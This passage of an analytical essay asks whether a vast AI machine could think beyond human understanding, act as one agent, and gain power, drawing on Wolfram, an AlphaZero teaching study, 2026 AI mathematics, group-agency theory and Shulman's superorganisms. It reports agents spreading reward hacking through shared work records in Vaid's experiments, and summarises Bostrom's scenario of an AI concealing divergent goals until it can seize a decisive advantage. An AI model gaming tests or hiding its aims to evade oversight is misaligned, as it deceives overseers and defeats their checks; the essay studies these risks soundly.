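A person who uses computers to catch up may still not understand the thoughts. In the forum discussion, one reply to Deutsch compares the person with the pencil to the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing the language. If there is any understanding, it belongs to the whole system of man and rules. The writer accepts that a future self could understand anything if hardware were added gradually until it became part of the person's own mind. But that future self couldn't explain it to the present one, any more than an adult could explain the mathematics behind semiconductors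 to a child in kindergarten. The child could learn to carry out each operation but wouldn't know what any of it was for.

So Deutsch's remedy works by turning people into larger minds. This may well be possible, and it would mean that humanity's successors could follow any thought, but it doesn't help people with the brains they have now.

Patel asked Deutsch whether the more than a fifth of American adults who score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with damaged brains. He attributes the differences among people to what they have learned and want to learn, which he compares to software. Even if he is right, those adults will not be able to check a quantum engineer's work any time soon. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short critique of Deutsch, similarly argues that two computers can both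 be universal in theory and still differ enormously in what they can finish.

The supernatural comparison is the weakest step in Deutsch's argument. In McGinn's example, monkeys cannot understand electrons, yet electrons are natural. To show that nothing natural is beyond us in the same way, Deutsch has to explain how people differ from monkeys. He says our ancestors made a single jump to universality. An alphabet makes a similar jump over picture-writing, because it can spell words nobody has coined yet. His explanation is plausible, since people have kept inventing concepts far from anything they evolved to deal with. But Deutsch concedes there might be several levels of universality, and he only "tentatively" assumes that the relevant abilities come together.

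### Wolfram's bigger brain

People can understand what a friend is thinking without following the brain's 10^15 operations a second, because a few words usually summarise them well enough. Whether people could follow a giant machine's thoughts therefore depends on whether those thoughts have short explanations. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and programming language designer, took up that question in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* in May 2025.

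He starts from the idea that new abilities appear once a brain reaches a certain size. Human language is possible with the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain, but apparently not with the 100 million he gives for a cat. Artificial networks have also gained new abilities as they have grown, so he asks what might become possible with 100 trillion neurons. We can't answer that from the number of neurons alone, because elephants have more neurons than people but no comparable language.

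Much of his answer rests on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only general way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. Two simple patterns, of a kind Wolfram has studied since the 1980s, show how irreducible processes differ from others. Both start with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and each new row goes below the last. In the first pattern, a cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. This pattern has a shortcut. Anyone can find the colour of a cell in the millionth row by comparing the binary digits of two numbers, about 20 digits each.

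The second pattern has a slightly different rule. A cell is black if its upper-left neighbour is black and the other two cells above it are white, or if the upper-left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. The middle column looks random, and Wolfram believes there is no shortcut for computing it. Finding the middle cell of the millionth row directly requires working through about half a trillion earlier cells. This work grows with the square of the number of rows, so a machine with a million times the computing power would get only a thousand times further in the same time.

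Brains can cope with the world because even irreducible systems contain what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, regular features that let someone predict an outcome without working through every step. For example, a physicist can calculate where a ball will land without tracking its atoms. Wolfram sees science as largely finding more of these pockets, and a bigger brain could hold more of them in mind at once. There are infinitely many, so no finite brain could find them all.

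Irreducibility limits the machine as well as us. If a process has no shortcut, the machine can't explain it either, and can only run it and report what happened. So irreducibility doesn't give the machine thoughts that are closed to us in McGinn's sense. Any such thoughts would have to involve shortcuts that the machine can use and we can't.

Wolfram first suggests that a larger brain would have more concepts. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while artificial networks already form millions of clusters of activity that he calls "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. He isn't sure how many would be useful outside the network that formed them. A larger vocabulary would let sentences use fewer nested phrases, as technical jargon already does, but it would take longer to learn and make shades of meaning harder to adjust.

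A vocabulary of millions is too large for one person to learn, but size alone doesn't put it beyond people collectively. Chemists have registered more than 200 million substances, and no chemist knows more than a tiny share of them, so they specialize and look up the rest.

Working memory may be a harder limit, because people can't pool it so easily. An adult can hold about five to seven items in mind at once. Most readers lose track of "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", although it is grammatical. A mind with more working memory might easily follow far deeper nesting. But a patient person can break the sentence into parts: a dog chased a cat, the cat caught a mouse, and the mouse squeaked. It is unclear whether people could understand every thought of a larger mind this way, or whether some thoughts would lose their meaning when divided.

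Wolfram thinks a bigger brain could also go further in abstraction. Mathematicians went from numbers to variables, then to functions, then to functions that operate on other functions. In four decades of watching people learn his programming language, he has found that they usually move up one level of abstraction at a time, after months or years of handling particular cases. Most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure to him once he understands them. That is some evidence for Deutsch's view, though it comes from someone unusually good at abstraction and covers only ideas that people have reached.

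One exception is the combinator, a device that logicians invented about a century ago for building any computation out of a few symbols with no familiar meaning. Wolfram suspects that combinators are beyond every brain-like system, including much larger ones. He is more hopeful about what he calls grand analogies, such as using an idea from relativity theory in evolutionary biology. These require detailed knowledge of many fields at once, and he thinks bigger brains or AI systems could make them in a way that is fundamentally "beyond us".

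Wolfram expects a bigger brain of the same design to keep our single thread of experience. A human brain turns signals from millions of sensors into one stream of decisions, perhaps because an animal can move in only one direction at a time. Speech and writing also run in a single line, so a mind with one thread could at least report its thoughts in order. A mind whose threads branched and merged would need a different architecture, not just more neurons. Wolfram thinks people would struggle to follow such a mind because they have trouble keeping track of several lines of thought at once.

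Wolfram describes two ways that talking to a bigger brain might go. It could presumably give us a rough explanation that we would understand, as adults do for a five-year-old. But we might also be like a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy, catching only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". Unlike the dog, the child can ask what a word means and will one day follow the full explanation. The essay doesn't establish which comparison fits us, because it relies on analogy and Wolfram's own experience rather than experiments, though chess provides a small experiment.

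### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, and it learned without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have and teach them to four of the world's best players. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world title in 2024.

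The team treated a concept as a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero computes as it considers a position. They searched for directions associated with a plan, using as few of the numbers as possible for each. They kept the concepts that helped another AI program choose better moves, if that program hadn't already learned them. From those, they kept only the ones containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

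The players first solved a set of these positions without help, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations for the same positions. Last, they solved new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into numbers of puzzles, the results were:

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
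|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Altogether, the players' score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or an easier second set could explain part of the gain.

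The players' comments are stronger evidence of understanding. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop only to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then moved it back to a more natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The player, who had moved the bishop directly to that square, saw the point immediately when shown the line and called it clever. The player found another plan, pushing a pawn in front of the king, "not natural", but it made sense given AlphaZero's calculations.

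Teaching didn't always work. One player, who was taught a concept about giving up a pawn for space, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a later one. Some players mentioned the right move in their notes but then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not ultimately beyond human grasp. Their method favoured that conclusion, because it discarded any concept that another program couldn't learn easily. It also looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form, so the ones hardest to teach may never have reached the human players. The players also remained far weaker than AlphaZero, because they could learn its ideas but not its capacity for calculation. Still, the study is good evidence that a system can be far better than people at something and have many thoughts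 that people can follow.

### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because the problems had defeated the experts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly one in eleven. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

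Mathematicians could recognise much of the model's thinking. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that used it, in the model's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". This closely resembles Wolfram's grand analogies. The model had connected distant fields, which no single mathematician knows enough to do routinely, but an expert in one of them could see what it had done.

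Then, in papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces match continuously if one can be turned into the other and back without tearing. The conjecture held that every space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the difference between continuous and smooth matches with the function y = x³. Going from x to y is smooth, but the curve of the reverse function, the cube root, becomes vertical at zero, so the map is smooth in only one direction.

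To disprove the conjecture, the model had to construct a space and rule out every possible smooth match with the sphere. Showing that one map fails would not be enough, because another might work. The model used invariants, which are quantities that must be equal whenever two spaces match smoothly. If the invariants differ, no smooth match exists.

The model gave two proofs, and at least one used tools that people had built. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised a research programme that Morrison had helped develop with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, whose central objects they had named lasagna modules. So the most impressive result of the year drew partly on concepts that mathematicians already had.

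We should expect this from a system that learned from human writing and worked on problems people had set. It also wrote up its results as papers for people to read, and a finished paper needn't resemble the thinking behind it. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. These proofs show that a machine can go beyond every mathematician without using alien ideas, but not whether a machine a million times the size of a brain would need such ideas.

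### Finding, checking and understanding

Finding an answer, checking it and understanding it are different things, though people often confuse them. Suppose someone wants the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. Finding them by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Understanding it means seeing that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Seeing this, unlike only checking the answer, lets a person solve other problems of the same kind.

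Mathematicians can now hand much of the checking to software too. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof must follow from fixed rules, and a small program tests each one. That program accepted one of the two proofs of the December result, the one that counts objects called monopoles. Anyone can therefore know that the conjecture is false without understanding why, which is the situation Vlerick and Boudry describe. When Morrison wrote, nobody had a Lean version of the lasagna proof, and Morrison invited readers to try to produce one with their own AI systems.

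Lean checks only the statement it receives. The December theorem covers the existence of a counterexample but, as GeekRadar points out, not the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spheres. People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In October, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is a much smaller job than reading the proofs, but it still requires real understanding.

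People had to check the other results, and OpenAI soon withdrew three and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing to find. A specialist may need weeks to read a difficult proof, so finding a proof can now cost less than having a person check it. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports fears that this will overwhelm peer review.

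Outside mathematics, an answer is easy to check when people can try it and see the result soon. A programmer can run the code, and an engineer can load a model of a bridge until it breaks. A drug is harder to check, because a trial takes years and a side effect could take thirty years to appear.

There is no easy way to check many of a government's most important decisions. Suppose a giant machine advises a central bank to raise interest rates, or a president to refuse a peace offer. The results would take years to appear, and nobody could rerun those years with the opposite choice. Even afterwards, people would disagree about whether the results were good, because they want different things. The same is true of a new constitution or a decision to build an even larger machine.

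People could judge the machine by its record, as they judge doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. This works when there are many similar cases, such as loans or weather forecasts. It is much less useful for a decision a country makes once in a century.

A president could ask the machine to explain its advice, and Wolfram is probably right that it would give an answer the president could understand. But an explanation that simple may leave out whatever made the advice good. If the machine gave an equally simple explanation for bad advice, the president might be unable to tell the good advice from the bad.

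## Would it be one actor or many?

Computing power equal to a million human brains could run one vast mind, a million copies of a smaller mind, or a million different minds with different aims. A president who distrusts the advice of such a machine could get a second opinion from it only if it contained another mind. To meet the second condition for a new kind of actor, the machine would have to act as one agent at the scale of a society.

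The machine's size alone would not be new. Walmart employs about 2 million people, and India has more than a billion citizens. A machine running a million human-like minds around the clock would work as many hours a week as 4.2 million people with 40-hour jobs, and several governments employ more people than that. If the machine differs in kind from a company or a state, it must be because its parts act together more closely than people do.

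Today they hardly act together at all, since the copies of a language model that serve a company's users work on unrelated requests.

### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed an account of when a group of individuals is itself an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an agent must have something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals for how they should be, and the ability to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. These conditions don't require consciousness.

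List argues that companies, courts, churches and states are agents, because social scientists can't explain what they do without treating them that way. Economists model a firm as a rational actor that seeks profit, and firms often fit that model better than any human does. A firm's members may disagree bitterly about what it should do, as long as the firm as a whole still acts as if it has goals. A random group of pedestrians isn't an agent, and neither is a group of workers on strike, who cooperate but remain separate agents.

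*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain into the water. They achieve a shared goal, but they aren't a group agent. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A coastguard service has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, and these usually determine what it would do in such cases.

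By this standard, a million copies answering unrelated requests are not a group agent, just as the pedestrians are not. They would be one if they had a common goal and a procedure for making plans, though a social club also meets that standard.

A vote on every question would not be enough to make them one. Suppose three copies are deciding whether to build a dam, and all agree that they should build it only if the river is strong enough and the ground is firm enough. They have surveyed different places and reached different conclusions:

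| | Is the river strong enough? | Is the ground firm enough? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for building the dam but votes against building it. List and Pettit have shown that no group can reliably keep its views consistent if it settles each question only by its members' opinions on that question. It needs some way to reason as a whole, and it may then hold views that none of its members holds. Copies with identical information would avoid the problem by agreeing about everything, but a million copies are useful largely because they can look at different things.

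### Goals, memory and communication

Copies of one network start with the same dispositions, but they don't necessarily share a goal. If each copy aims to make its own project succeed, a million copies have a million different goals, just as identical twins can compete for the same job. Copies share a goal only if they all aim for the same result, regardless of which copy achieves it.

They also need to share what they learn. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology point out that a single AI agent can draw on everything it has done so far, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. The researchers call the resulting loss a coordination tax.

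A rough calculation shows how much information could be lost in coordinating a million agents. Suppose each agent writes a 1,000-token report, and a coordinator can read a million tokens at once. Each coordinator can then handle 1,000 agents, so a thousand coordinators and a chief could run the whole organisation with two levels of management. A human organisation of the same size would need seven if each manager supervised eight people. But each coordinator has to reduce a thousand reports to a single 1,000-token report. The chief therefore reads a million tokens about the work of a million agents, an average of one token, or less than a word, per agent.

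Signal delay, measured by the latency ratio, is a smaller problem unless the minds think much faster than people. The delay a machine can tolerate also depends on the job. Daily reports might be enough for building a dam but not for landing an aircraft.

An animal may need a single stream of decisions, as Wolfram suggested, because it can't go two ways at once. A machine that controlled a million robots or bank accounts could do a million things at once, so it wouldn't need a single stream. It would act as one actor only if its makers deliberately unified it or if competition favoured the most unified machines.

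### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at an AI safety institute in California, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would do that. He was writing about emulations, software that imitates particular people's brains closely enough to do those people's work. By "superorganism" he meant a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

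The economic advantage comes from copying and deleting emulations freely. People work much better when rested and interested, so a company could save an emulation at its best moment, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The company could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the ones that learned most, and start the next round from those. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such a scheme, while members of a superorganism would accept it.

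Owners could also use copying to ensure loyalty. They could put copies of one saved mind through staged temptations while monitoring their software, then use only minds that passed. In a free market, cheap copying would drive emulations' wages down to the cost of the hardware they ran on. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid independent emulations for that hardware. A country that forbade all this might fall behind one that allowed it.

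Members' willingness to die would also be an advantage in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace after building new hardware from the spoils. A completely destroyed enemy might not leave many spoils, but the example still shows why threats that deter people might not deter a group of copies.

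In the extreme case, copies of one trusted mind could staff an entire army, police force and civil service, with one copy watching each of the other residents. Shulman thought such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. Rival superorganisms could make treaties work by forming joint inspection teams and resetting the inspectors' memories afterwards, so that nobody could use what they had seen for an attack. Enough of these agreements would turn many superorganisms into something close to a world government.

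Shulman had to explain why copies of human beings would accept deletion. He relied in part on a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Developers of language models already do the engineering that the scheme requires, starting every copy from the same saved state and ending it when the task is done. But the copies lack the common aim that the scheme also requires, because they serve millions of users who want different things.

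Copies also drift apart as they have different experiences, and their values might change. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved state. This loses whatever the copy has learned, which is a serious loss on a project that lasts for years. The owners can save a new state that includes the learning, but then they have to test its loyalty again. A superorganism therefore has to balance unity against experience, as human organisations do when they move officials between posts to prevent local loyalties.

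### Mistakes that every copy makes

Even copies that stayed perfectly loyal would tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the advisers are identical and have the same information, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many advisers there are.

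Real copies fall between these cases. When n advisers estimate a number and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about 10 independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. The president who asks a second copy of the machine may therefore gain very little.

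Having one agent check the others can help with ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked without contact, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator that checked their work. Those figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed at their tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. But a checker that is another copy of the same agent will tend to miss whatever the first copy missed.

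### Companies and states

The Microsoft economist Glen Weyl said in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of collective systems (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). In the abstract of *Foom update* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that firms and nations, like tools and machines, are powerful things that people built to extend their reach and then learned to control.

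Hanson holds that people usually learn how to control things from real examples, so someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful planning for cars or international courts. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique, quotes his advice that people should mostly either save their resources until they have concrete advanced AI systems to study, or get better at controlling the organisations they already have. Hanson admits that organisations are hard to keep in line, but he thinks people manage it well enough to go on living with them.

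This counts against the idea that an actor far more capable than any individual must be a catastrophe. But companies are weak examples of superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* considers them superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that a company consists almost entirely of people, so it can't rewrite the basic methods by which it thinks. Companies that try to improve themselves often end up with more bureaucracy. They also can't think faster than their employees, because adding people doesn't speed up each person's thinking.

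Communication inside a company is also slow. People speak about 150 words a minute, and a decision may wait weeks for a meeting. The blogger Benkard argues that simulated neurons could communicate so much faster that the difference would become one of kind, and that an AI could grow far larger than any company. This is plausible for a single integrated network, but a million agents that exchange written reports would communicate more like a company, only faster.

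Companies and states also depend on their members' consent, in a minimal sense. Pettit notes that ants and bees form something like a group agent automatically, while a human group agent works only if its members knowingly go along with it. They may do so unwillingly, like a worker who would otherwise starve, but they can still refuse. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In a state staffed by Shulman's copies, cooperation would be more automatic, as it is among bees.

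List makes the same contrast more calmly. He describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware, and observes that companies need people to take part in their decisions, while electronic systems don't. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that a fence can keep people in one place because they can't leave their bodies behind, but software can move to another computer. For now, though, people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres, so even a perfectly unified machine would depend on their consent.

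### Teams of AI agents

Hanson wanted to wait for real systems, and by late 2025 teams of AI agents were common enough to study. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system put their answers together. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams discussed the work among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. They gave the single agents and the teams equal computing budgets, which made the study a small-scale test of whether a fixed amount of computing power does better as one thinker or several.

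| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of the best kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

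Across every kind of team and task, working together lowered performance by an average of only 0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, the best teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computing that the team needed for reasoning.

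The study also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do a task more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that better models gain less from teamwork on the same tasks, though people will also give them harder ones. The teams had at most four agents and used 2025 models, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a million agents would perform in 2030.

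Part of the problem will remain however good the models become, because some steps can't begin until others have finished. If a share s of a job has to be done in order, n workers can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times faster than one worker. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When just 1% of a job is sequential, a million copies can't speed it up more than a hundredfold. A million copies would therefore be a formidable workforce for searching a million archives, but for a long chain of reasoning it might be better to have one very fast mind.

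Larger teams can also use more tokens per agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined teams of agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, then increased. Eight agents form 28 possible pairs, while a million form about 500 billion, so a giant machine could not let every part communicate directly with every other. It would need to divide its parts into groups, and those groups can develop behavior that the part in charge never detects.

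### When copies lead one another astray

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how easily such habits can spread. In 17 experiments, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. An honest agent could submit its correct program anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

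Most of the experiments used copies of one OpenAI model. When the copies worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The network and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the agents had read.

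Rejecting the cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where it still showed agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, 59 also cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. Nobody marked any work as accepted. On the first programming problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

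These results weaken Shulman's assumption that an owner can test one saved mind and then trust its copies. Agents tested one at a time would usually have followed the rule. But another of Vaid's experiments supports Shulman's cure of starting again from the saved state, which removed most of the bad influence. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

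The cheating did not always spread. On the second programming problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one model for all the networks, and tested only programming, so we can't infer from these figures how often a large group of agents would go wrong in ordinary work.

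The cheating agents show that copies can influence one another strongly without forming one agent. They had no common plan, and no central controller decided that the network should cheat. Their behaviour was closer to a fashion or a bank run. A machine made this way would lack both the independent opinions of a crowd and the discipline of a good army. To make something more unified than a state, engineers would have to build in common goals, a shared memory and a way to correct members that strayed. No experiment has yet tested such a system at anything near the scale of a million brains.

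### Schneider's global brain

A single actor might also form without anyone designing it. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that AI systems will connect with search engines, apps and household devices into one or more networks that span the planet and develop goals of their own. People would be part of such a global brain because their phones and other devices would pass information to and from it. Schneider thinks that AI systems are already capable enough for this and that many people are already connected. She finds it hard to tell whether a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if present trends continue.

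The connections alone don't meet List's conditions for being a single actor. A stock market also links people and machines around the world and adapts to news, but we can explain its movements by what the traders want, without supposing that the market wants anything. A global brain would have to pursue a goal of its own as circumstances changed, and Schneider's examples of growing integration don't establish such a goal.

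But her worry about control applies even if it isn't an agent. If services from different companies combine into one system, each company may test its own product thoroughly while nobody tests the combination. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so a company that tested them one at a time would have had little reason to worry.

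## How much power would greater intelligence give it?

Even if engineers overcame these problems and built a machine that thought far better than any person and acted as one agent, it might not get its way. The cleverest person in a country rarely runs it, and a brilliant prisoner can spend a lifetime in a cell. Power, the ability to bring about an outcome even when others resist, usually takes money, weapons, allies, information and some luck as well as intelligence. Writers on AI disagree about how much of this a machine could get through intelligence alone.

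### Bostrom's route to dominance

*Superintelligence 8*, another part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the six abilities he listed as especially useful to a machine trying to take control of the world. Improving its own intelligence would let the machine get better at everything else. Strategic planning would help it overcome opposition, and social manipulation would win it supporters or persuade people to release it. It could also steal money and hardware by hacking into computers, invent weapons and surveillance systems, and earn money to pay for the rest.

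The machine wouldn't need all six abilities at the start. If it were good enough at AI research, it could give itself the social skills it lacked. Bostrom called these abilities superpowers, meaning that the machine would have to be far better at them than other agents. A superb hacker wouldn't have a superpower if everyone else's defences were just as good.

Bostrom's scenario begins with a program that improves its own design, setting off what Good called an intelligence explosion. If the program's goals differ from its makers', it hides the difference and behaves well while preparing in secret. It acts openly only when nobody can stop it. By then it has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

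Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how quickly the machines improve. Suppose that ability can be expressed as a multiple and that the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as able as its rival, which is hardly enough to conquer others. If it doubles every week, the leader is 67 million times as able. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the same reasoning about countries, that the first to build a self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

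### Reinvesting intelligence

Ability would double every week only if each improvement quickly led to others. Yudkowsky made this the central issue of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using the intelligence it has to develop better chips and algorithms.

A simple multiplier shows why the rate of return matters so much. Suppose one unit of improvement lets the machine find k further units, and each of those lets it find k more. If k is less than 1, the total improvement is

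1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

When k is 0.5, the machine ends up with twice the original improvement and then stops. When k is 0.99, it ends up with a hundred times as much. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the machine keeps improving until something else stops it, such as a shortage of electricity. A tiny increase in k, from just below 1 to 1, can therefore remove the limit on the total improvement.

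Nobody knows what k is for AI research, and it might fall as the machine used up the easiest improvements. Yudkowsky wanted each side of the debate to write down the curve it believed in, so they could check it against history.

Some reinvestment already happens through the market. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which AI earns money, its owners buy more chips, and the chips make the AI more useful. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, which should earn almost twice as much, and they can also train better models. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger than the evidence for machines improving their own algorithms. But this loop is slower, because people have to build the chip factories and power stations.

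Reinvestment doesn't necessarily produce a single winner either. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that a machine can improve itself quickly without pulling ahead of its rivals, because pulling ahead requires it to improve faster by working on itself than by any other means. Human scientists learn far more from one another's papers than they could discover alone. If machines also gained most by sharing ideas, they would tend to advance together.

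The economists Trammell and Korinek add that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself. A machine that has designed a better version of itself still needs people or robots to build the hardware it runs on, and the world is still hard to predict.

### Predicting a chaotic world

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a report for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued that chaos would limit what a machine could predict, even if its computing power and memory were limited only by the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two situations that look identical at first soon become completely different.

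Suppose a forecaster's measurements contain a small error δ₀, which grows at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is δ₀e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some larger size Δ, which happens at time

T = ln(Δ / δ₀) / λ.

If the forecaster measures a million times more accurately, δ₀ becomes a millionth of what it was. The useful forecast then lasts longer by

ln(1,000,000) / λ ≈ 13.8 / λ.

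Here 1/λ is the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Measuring a million times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by about 14 of these periods, and measuring a billion times more precisely extends it by about 21.

In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, each time the ball bounces off a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely lets someone predict fewer than nine extra bounces.

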